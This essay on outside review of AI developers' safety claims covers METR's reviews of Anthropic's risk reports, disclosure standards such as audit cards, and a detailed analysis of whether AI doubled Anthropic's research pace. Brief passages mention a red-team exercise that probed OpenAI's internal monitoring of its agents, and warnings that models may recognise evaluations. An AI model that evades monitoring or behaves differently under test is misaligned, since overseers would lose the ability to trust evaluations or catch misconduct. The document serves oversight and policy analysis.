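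METR usually explains its terms in the review itself. For its March 2026 review of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. It also tried to mark where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence, so readers can tell which parts they can check and which they have to take on trust. For its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR described the process in an appendix. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, so a developer's invitation doesn't guarantee a favorable review. METR can also accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, which is how Mowshowitz summed up its response to a risk report in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

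In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against those companies. The companies let METR test internal models, read their reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve what non-public evidence METR published. Near the start of the public version, METR stated that it had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions except where the report said so. Such a statement takes little effort to write and is very useful, because a reviewer who could not honestly make it would have to leave it out.

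Most evaluation reports used to disclose much less. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. It scored each report on nine items, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The scores measured only how thoroughly a report described the work, so a report could get full marks if it included a statement that nobody had reviewed its methods and explained why.

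The average across all items was 0.86. Reports scored highest on describing their limitations (1.30), what they had evaluated (1.25) and how they had evaluated it (1.15). They averaged 0.75 on who the auditors were. Twelve reports described the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their record of evaluations. The average for access and resources was 0.35, and 13 of the 20 reports gave no information on either.

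The lowest score, 0.15, was for integrity, which covers how the developer chose the auditors and how they were paid. Seven of the 20 reports came from outside groups (METR, Apollo and the UK institute), and all seven scored 0. The three reports that scored above 0 were developers' own papers. Some outside groups may have explained their funding elsewhere, such as on their websites, but someone reading only the report could not have known who paid for it.

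Staufer and colleagues propose that every report include an audit card, a standard summary of these items along with the evaluation's assumptions and when its findings go out of date. They allow for redactions and for anonymous information about auditors. Their sample of reports is small, and they chose it themselves. Practice has since improved in places, as SecureBio's disclosure of its four days shows. Transluce has promised to document its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard.

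A card can't show that a review was good. Even a complete card would give a false impression if the developer had hidden a damaging file. But a card would save readers from reconstructing the terms of the review from press reports, and they would easily notice a blank box.

### How much a review can assure

Readers who know the terms of a review must still work out how much confidence those terms justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as a common scale for that confidence.

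- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all developers of leading models.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
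- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction. Auditors take less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and procedures. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible either, and would need new technical methods as well as new institutions.

Only the highest level on this scale offers assurance that an auditor would catch a company that was lying, though most people would probably expect that of any audit. METR acknowledged after its 2025 review of an Anthropic report that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the process. Employee-like access makes lying harder, because six people working in the same building can compare what they are told with what they see. Such access probably belongs around AAL-2. Several of OpenAI's November pilots look closer to AAL-1, with unusually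 good access to a narrow subject.

Brundage and colleagues want a review's conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A review of Fable 5, for example, would soon have needed an argument that its conclusions still applied to Fable 5.1. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would be among the likely auditors, helped write the paper, although being listed as an author does not mean agreeing with all of it. Their interest is a reason to pay attention to the proposal that someone else check the auditors. The main practical difficulty is that a single level has to cover several different things. A team might have complete access to the records of one training run and none to the board's minutes, and a single level would hide the difference.

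### Witnesses and rituals

Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer described an early form of outside review in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985). In the 1660s Robert Boyle studied air with a pump that sucked it out of a glass vessel. Pumps were expensive and leaked, so few people could see the experiments. Boyle performed them in front of respectable witnesses, who could vouch for the results. He also wrote them up in great detail, including the failures, so that readers could picture them almost as if they had been there. Shapin and Schaffer call this virtual witnessing. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes objected that the Royal Society, where Boyle's circle met, was not a public place, because its members decided who could come in.

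Hobbes's objection applies to most outside reviews of AI, because the developer decides who gets access and sometimes approves each reviewer. Detailed reports can make up for some of this, since a reader who knows what the reviewers tried can judge whether they tried hard enough. Where a report is redacted, the reader has to trust the reviewers again. Boyle's readers could also, at least in principle, build their own air pump and repeat his experiments, but nobody outside the company can rerun a test on a model that it never releases.

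A reviewer who sees only what the developer selects adds less than one who can choose what to examine. This makes METR's ability to set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run more valuable than its headline access suggests, and a review of a finished risk report less valuable. Private documents can still change a reviewer's view of a public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report stated one claim with less confidence than the public version did.

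Michael Power, an accounting scholar, raised a different doubt in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), that audits could reassure people whether or not they learned anything from them. As audits spread through British hospitals, universities and other institutions, auditors often could not judge the medical care or the teaching directly, so they checked whether the organisation had systems for controlling it. An organisation could satisfy them by keeping good records while the work went on much as before.

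Power's doubt applies most strongly to a review that checks only whether a developer has a framework, ran the promised tests and filed the results. A company can do all this with weak tests. Brundage and colleagues also warn that AI auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". Power's doubt applies less to reviewers who attack the systems themselves, because they can find flaws that a check for the system's existence can miss. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its staff and a Redwood researcher had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. They found several vulnerabilities, and discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all of those runs for its most capable models.

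A review can fail Power's test even when the reviewers do excellent work. If a system card mentions that an outside group tested the model but leaves out what it found, readers learn only that a respectable organisation did some testing. The commitment to independent evaluation in the White House accord that the developers signed in September has a similar problem, because it doesn't specify how the reviews should be done.

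Outside reviewers have responded to doubts about their work. Conrad Stosz, who heads governance at Transluce and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, accepts that transparency is poor but told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence anyone has about the safety of models. METR has tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees all the developers and that it would tell the public if anything really concerning were happening. Transluce has written that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public scrutiny. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of its pilot.

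These answers partly address Power's complaint, since a review that openly describes its limits is less likely to give false comfort. They do less to address Hobbes's, because the developer still controls access. A reviewer's strongest response to bad terms is to refuse the work and explain why, but then it loses access and the public gets no review. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, thinks reviewers accept rushed schedules because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to set how extensive they must be.

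## A worked case: Anthropic's claims about automated research

METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk from automated research more than once in 2026, and on different terms. The risk is that AI models do so much scientific and engineering work that progress becomes dangerously fast. In February, Anthropic rated this risk very low, and in May, METR criticised its argument. In August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In November, METR published the results of 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. Few other safety claims can be followed this far using public evidence.

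In the February report, Anthropic explained why faster research could be dangerous. A government with a large lead in AI could turn it into military power or surveillance. Models that did most of the research while pursuing their own goals could cause unlimited harm. And if AI sped up AI research itself, many other risks could arrive at once. Anthropic's best guess was that automated research would be the threat most likely to transform the world, though its staff had not agreed on an estimate of the probability.

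### The February claim

Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low", the lowest of the report's four ratings. It rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The argument was about Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, and extended to its other models because they were weaker.

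The threshold was a model that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams" in fields such as energy, weapons or AI. A model could cross it by replacing researchers or by making them much faster. Anthropic's argument was almost entirely about replacement. It compared Opus 4.6 with an entry-level researcher, reasonably assuming that a model that can't do that job can't replace a whole team.

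Most of the tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. It solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems, and it reached or nearly reached the top of the scale on most tasks in an internal suite of AI research problems. The designer of another internal suite had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Scoring above 0.6 doesn't show that the model could do the job, because the tasks were scaled-down versions of real projects. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady for about a year.

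The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, assuming improvements in tooling and scaffolding (the software built around a model to help it work). Anthropic included people from infrastructure and maintenance roles to make the group more representative. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. The staff said that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

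The same 16 people estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as productive. These estimates are relevant to the other half of the threshold, dramatic acceleration, but Anthropic remarked only that the gain was smaller than in its earlier surveys, which had focused on the heaviest users.

### What METR found in the survey

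Anthropic left the survey questions out of its report but gave them to METR. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that the lowest answer available to the most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Anthropic could have reported the same result if all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%. A 40% chance of an artificial junior researcher by early summer is hard to describe as a very low risk.

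The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and Anthropic told staff in the opening sentence that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4, a stricter tier of protections, in or out. The table with the key question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these problems minor. It was more concerned about the missing low-probability answers and about whether staff could judge such things at all, since its own trials had made it sceptical of people's reports of how AI affects their work.

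Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer, as Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic messaged the five directly to clarify their answers, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up was sensible because people do misread survey questions, but Anthropic questioned only those whose answers implied more risk, and people who chose the lowest answer could have misread the question too. METR saw summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

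One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply among the negatives. METR's more accurate version was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer. The error was small, but it made support look unanimous when one answer was missing.

Even if none of the 16 had truly believed that the model met the threshold, the result would have been weak evidence. If Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, the 95% upper bound on the share of its technical staff who believed this would still have been about 17%. Before the follow-up, the share in the sample was 31%.

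METR also objected to the reasoning that connected the survey to the risk. If models did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, AI research would not be fully automated, but AI progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for every other field without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted to see evidence.

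METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's "very low" risk rating if it had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed with the rating because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research independently in the important fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated any of them. In its table of verdicts, METR agreed that the model could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it was "uncertain" whether the first point was enough to call the risk low.

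METR's tests support its argument better than the lack of public reports does, because AI research would probably be automated first inside the companies that build the models, and they don't announce everything they do. Some of METR's evidence also came from the months after Anthropic's February report. So by May there were better reasons to believe the claim than those Anthropic had published.

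METR recommended a survey with neutral wording and more respondents that either offered an answer for chances below 1% or accepted any percentage. It updated its review expecting Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and to call the assumed scaffolding improvements "modest", as the survey had. Anthropic could have vetoed the review under the terms then in force, but the review appeared in full, including the survey wording and the criticism.

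### From replacing researchers to speeding them up

By summer the evidence on speed was stronger. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures quantity rather than quality.

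Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure would imply about research output. In every economic model he tried, the gain from coding agents alone was more than a factor of two, if a line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. That is a big assumption, since AI models can write long-winded code. Kwa noted that colleagues at METR disagreed with him and that his mathematics had been checked by Claude but not by another person.

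Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the pace of AI progress, because research also needs computers to run experiments on. Suppose that output and computing power matter equally, so that the pace of progress rises with the square root of each. Doubling researchers' output alone would then speed up progress by about 41%, and doubling the pace would require four times the output. Researchers could therefore become much more productive while AI progress sped up only modestly.

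The difference mattered because Anthropic's threshold in August was about pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes it as a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with the rate before AI sped it up, "attributable to automation of AI R&D". Anthropic called this a "potential early warning" of the danger it feared most, an explosive phase in which a single year brought the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in resources.

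Anthropic planned to finish several safeguards by the time its models reached the early-warning threshold, including ambitious projects to protect its systems against the strongest attackers, and full logs of its AI development that AI would search for signs of trouble. When Anthropic concluded that it hadn't reached the threshold, it also concluded that these safeguards were not yet due.

The August report covered the period up to 15 July and included an internal model called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems and that AI had made research significantly faster, but that the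 company did not believe research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Anthropic's argument that models could not replace its researchers was better than in February. Its new test, CoBench, uses problems that Anthropic staff had already solved and measures how often a model finds the root cause. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a score of 85% would represent a model able to stand in for its whole research staff, and stating that threshold lets readers dispute it. The test covers only diagnosis, so it leaves out choosing what to work on, which Anthropic's staff had named as a weakness in February.

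Meanwhile, the comparison with a junior employee had stopped being useful. Mowshowitz reads the report as saying that substantial numbers of engineers now thought models might replace junior staff within several months. Anthropic could reasonably stop using the comparison, since it had only been a quick way to rule out something bigger. But a reader who saw "threshold not met" in both reports might not notice that Anthropic was answering a harder question in August than it had asked its staff in February.

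The argument about pace was weaker. Anthropic relied partly on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one measure. The Opus models were on the long-run trend, while Mythos was several months ahead of it. Anthropic believed AI had not caused the jump, so the jump didn't count towards the threshold. This may be right, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, and the estimate came from employees of the company whose obligations depended on it. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the graph with how fast AI seemed to be moving.

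Anthropic responded to METR's complaint about other fields by asking about robotics, biotechnology, energy, semiconductors and several more, but the evidence was thin. The estimate of a 10% acceleration in robotics came from one interviewee.

METR later read both the public and private versions of the August report, along with other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This judgement about the summer doesn't by itself show that the July models crossed the threshold, since the public version could understate an acceleration that was still less than a doubling.

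### Eleven weeks with the internal data

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees. Anthropic withheld a small number of items as too sensitive.

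METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Put another way, Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it, according to METR as quoted by Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR also judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the statistical interval because a benchmark index can be wrong in ways that the spread of its scores doesn't reveal. The acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier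 progress, which would make the recent gain look bigger. Chan and Huamani report some disagreement within METR's team.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, puts METR's best guess at about 80%. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that do the same in turn.) Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not yet work alone, though METR saw signs that AI's independent contributions would soon matter more. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as new data arrived.

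METR also had new self-reports from staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In the February survey, the median answer had been a doubling of productivity. The new figures came from informal Slack polls, and METR called such reports hard to interpret. It had also doubted the February survey, when the answers were reassuring. In the illustration above, a twelvefold gain in output would make progress about 3.5 times as fast. If the pace had only doubled, either the staff were exaggerating or something else, such as computing power, was limiting research more than the illustration assumes.

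Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold by October depends on how one reads the threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the earlier pace. The ends of METR's statistical interval give 1.4 and 2.4. On this reading, the best guess is just short of a doubling, but the interval includes one, so the evidence can't settle the matter. However, the threshold refers to the pace before AI sped research up, and AI may already have been helping before October 2025. If so, the true baseline is lower and the multiple is higher. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

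None of this shows that Anthropic was wrong in August. Model 2 finished training in July, but the August report could not have included scores for Model 3, which finished in August or September, or Model 4, which finished in September or October. Mowshowitz notes that the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in the system card for a Haiku model, to 1.9. METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. So AI's contribution was probably smaller in July than in October, even if the overall pace was already high. October's figure is some evidence about July, but METR's remark about understatement is more direct evidence.

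### What the redactions leave to check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, and could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. The full report METR submitted was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

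| METR's finding | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Benchmark results for released models, and whether the slope fits the scores shown | The scores of Models 2, 3 and 4 |
| Growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration | Rough outside estimates for released models | Anthropic's records of training computation |
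| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Whether public signs, such as the growth in code, point the same way | Most of the reasoning behind the figure |
| No serious bottleneck is in sight | Very little | The analysis, which Anthropic redacted |

It is therefore easier to check whether progress has sped up than why. Anyone can run benchmarks on Anthropic's public models, although the change is less clear without the internal ones. The threshold depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused, and outsiders have to rely mainly on what METR says about that.

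Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risk that METR was worried about. He also called the information commercially sensitive. Because he gave both a public-safety reason and a commercial reason for the same redactions, an outsider can't tell whether either alone would have justified all of them. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

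METR's statement about the redactions, available in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for questions this serious. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. METR's description only partly supports this inference, because informative evidence can be ambiguous and so may not strengthen the case.

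METR had better terms in November than the veto it had accepted in the spring, but the public learned less about the decisive evidence. Readers in May could see the survey question and work out what was wrong with it. METR could publish a more alarming conclusion in November, but it had to leave out much of the information readers would need to check that conclusion for mistakes.

### Right for insufficient reasons

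Setting the arguments out in Toulmin's terms shows which parts changed.

| | Anthropic, February | METR, May | Anthropic, August | METR, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Catastrophic risk is very low | The same | AI has made research faster but has not doubled its pace | The pace has about doubled, mostly because of AI |
| Grounds | A staff survey, after most tests had saturated | METR's own tests, and no credible reports of automation | CoBench, the index and staff judgement | The index, internal records and interviews |
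| Warrant | A model that can't replace a junior researcher can't make research dangerously fast | A model that fails these tests can't automate a whole field | Below a doubling, explosive progress is not close | The index tracks real ability, and other causes can't explain a lasting rise |
| Qualifier | None on the rating itself | Uncertain whether ruling out full automation is enough | Growing uncertainty | The true figure could be 1.3 or 3 |
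| Rebuttal | AI speeds up research without replacing anyone | Automation happens out of public view | AI caused more of the recent gains than Anthropic thinks | Messy research has not sped up as much as benchmarks |

The February claim was probably true. METR agreed with it after looking for reasons to disagree, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to research by Opus 4.6. But the evidence Anthropic offered gave the claim little support. Its survey could have produced the same result for a considerably more dangerous model, because the lowest answer option covered everything up to 50% and Anthropic followed up only on the worrying replies.

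Anthropic's February argument overlooked a possibility that METR raised in May, that AI could speed up research without replacing researchers. By October, METR's staff interviews mostly described this kind of speedup. A reader who had accepted the February argument would have been watching for a model that could do a junior researcher's job, and might have seen no cause for concern while the pace of progress doubled. Anthropic had also based its argument partly on progress having been steady, which may already have been wrong in February, since METR later dated the acceleration to the October before. Four months of noisy scores would hardly have shown the change, and Anthropic had said that its confidence was low.

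METR's practice of grading the claim and the argument separately is worth copying. Readers tend to look for faults in an argument only after its conclusion turns out to be wrong. This breaks Bloor's symmetry rule, and it means weak methods stay in use as long as the models stay safe. A developer whose weak survey gave the right answer by luck has little reason to replace it before the next model. METR's criticism may have given Anthropic a reason, since Anthropic made acceleration central to its August report. But Anthropic would have had to change its method anyway, because its tests were saturated.

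The same standard applies to METR. Its November conclusion may well be right, but the reasons it could publish are not enough to establish how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR told its readers this, but Anthropic gave no such warning about its survey in February.

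## Who uses safety claims and what they gain

In August, Anthropic claimed that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Anthropic was the first to use this claim, because it meant that several expensive safeguards were not yet due. Other people use what developers publish to decide whether to buy a model or shares, take a job, or write a law. Most can't check the tests, and many never read them.

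A developer nearly always gains something when people accept its safety claim. The gain doesn't make the claim false or show that the developer made it in order to benefit. To show that intent, a critic needs stronger evidence, such as an internal message.

### Customers and insurers

Large regulated companies may decide whether to buy a model based on the safety of their own data rather than the risk of weapons or rogue models. Anthropic used to offer these customers zero data retention, analysing their prompts and the model's replies and then discarding them. Starting with Fable 5, it withdrew the offer for its most capable models and kept the data for 30 days. It explained that the most sophisticated misuse spreads across many sessions and accounts, so scanning each exchange separately would miss it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your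 Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), companies in regulated industries understood this argument but still couldn't use the models, because letting Anthropic store their data meant notifying their own customers and reworking contracts.

Eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of several big American banks spent months working with Anthropic on who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated review could see, and when a human could look. In September, Anthropic launched a version in which the logs stay in the customer's cloud storage and the alerts go to the customer's staff. That probably works well against a thief using a stolen password, whom the customer would want to stop. It works less well if the customer's own managers are misusing the model, because nobody at Anthropic reads the alerts.

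Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, but they were large buyers who chose to take part. A small firm with no security team may read no more than the word "robust" on the product page.

Insurers could be especially useful readers of safety claims, because a premium puts a price on a risk. So far they mostly come up as companies that might refuse coverage. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports, citing The Wall Street Journal, that Anthropic told investors the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure. This is weak evidence about how likely such an incident is, since an insurer may refuse to cover a loss it could never pay, however improbable. There is little public evidence that insurers use system cards to set premiums.

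### The same risks, addressed to investors

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including a list of "risk factors" that could hurt investors. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. CBS News counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

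Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In a draft that Reuters saw in September, it also wrote that "potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts creates a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) also quotes a warning that models may have capabilities the company discovers only after a serious incident.

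These sentences sound far more alarming than the "low" and "very low" ratings in Anthropic's system cards and risk reports, but they don't contradict them. In a risk report Anthropic says how large it thinks a risk is, while in the filing it lists what could happen, with hardly any indication of how probable it is. A company faces more legal trouble for leaving a risk out of a prospectus than for including an unlikely one, so the list is a good guide to which failures Anthropic considers possible but not to how likely they are. Readers can use it as a checklist for system cards. For example, if Anthropic tells investors that models recognise its tests, a system card that reaches a confident conclusion should give a reason to think that recognition didn't produce it.

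The length of Anthropic's risk section is weaker evidence of candour than much of the press coverage implied. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's list also covers competition, computing costs and opposition to data centres. Still, Wang and Soni found that SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave only about 38 pages to its risk factors, so Anthropic wrote much more than the most similar company to go public this year.

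The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing treat harm to other people mainly as a cost to shareholders. Anthropic wrote that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which would raise the likelihood of incidents and "could adversely affect our business", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Informing investors is the purpose of a prospectus, but Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second one, about the risks to everybody else.

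Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also presents safety as a reason to invest. On the cover, the company calls its legal structure "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" and reported that Anthropic also wrote, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

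Anthropic similarly wrote in the draft that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI, but also that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It didn't say how much it spends.

Anthropic's governance structure is partly a warning to investors that the company may choose safety over profit. A single share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The arrangement would protect the founders from impatient shareholders if they wanted to slow down, but it would equally protect a decision to speed up.

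Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, while most reporters found it startling. They probably disagree because they compared it with different things, since the filing is alarming compared with other companies' prospectuses but mild compared with the essays of Anthropic's chief executive. The filing also carries no official endorsement, and its cover has to state that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of it.

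### Staff, rivals and people who check

Safety claims also help a developer hire. The researchers who left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic said they wanted to put safety first. According to *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, leading figures in the safety community advised engineers to apply and sympathetic billionaires invested. According to the website The State of AI, Jacob Coxon joined in 2026 because of the company's safety reputation. He told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. By September he had resigned with a public warning about extinction.

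So a safety reputation can attract people who care about safety, who then improve the work or expose its limits by leaving. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, another post on the same forum, is harsher. It argues that Anthropic's early writings committed the company to push for a pause if the evidence turned bad, but that Anthropic never made clear how it would decide to stop. An applicant can ask about this in an interview. A vague answer would show that the early writings are a weak promise, though not that they were insincere.

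Rival developers use each other's claims as a standard to copy or as an excuse. When Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023, it hoped to start a "race to the top" in which competition would push companies to solve safety problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within nine months, which fits that hope, though they may have been planning to anyway. Competition later gave all three companies a reason to make some of their commitments depend on what the others did.

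Smaller developers have a different complaint. In August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others to review a voluntary framework for testing models, and declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics worried the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Companies that can't see the test can't prepare for it or tell customers that they would pass.

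Journalists compare developers' safety claims with earlier ones. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the protections it calls ASL-3, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the 2023 policy had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before reaching ASL-3. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete updated the article but noted that the original promise had also covered tests for early warning signs. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up PDF that its version history linked to without summarising, so few people other than a reporter looking for a story would have found it.

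Some researchers use the claims to grade developers. SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, and to 1.7 a year later. The first cut came after Anthropic replaced numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb links each loosening of Anthropic's safety policy to a higher company valuation. But Anthropic's valuation rose throughout the period, so even a change that made the policy stricter would have coincided with a higher valuation.

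Others try to make the underlying scores comparable. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published test results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so a customer or an official who wants a second opinion on a score will usually find none. That figure covers all kinds of benchmark, not only safety tests. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. The team also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff and found that different readers needed different facts, so their tool shows the same results in one view for researchers and another for policymakers.

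### The White House accord

Governments can use safety claims as a substitute for rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The company signers were chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

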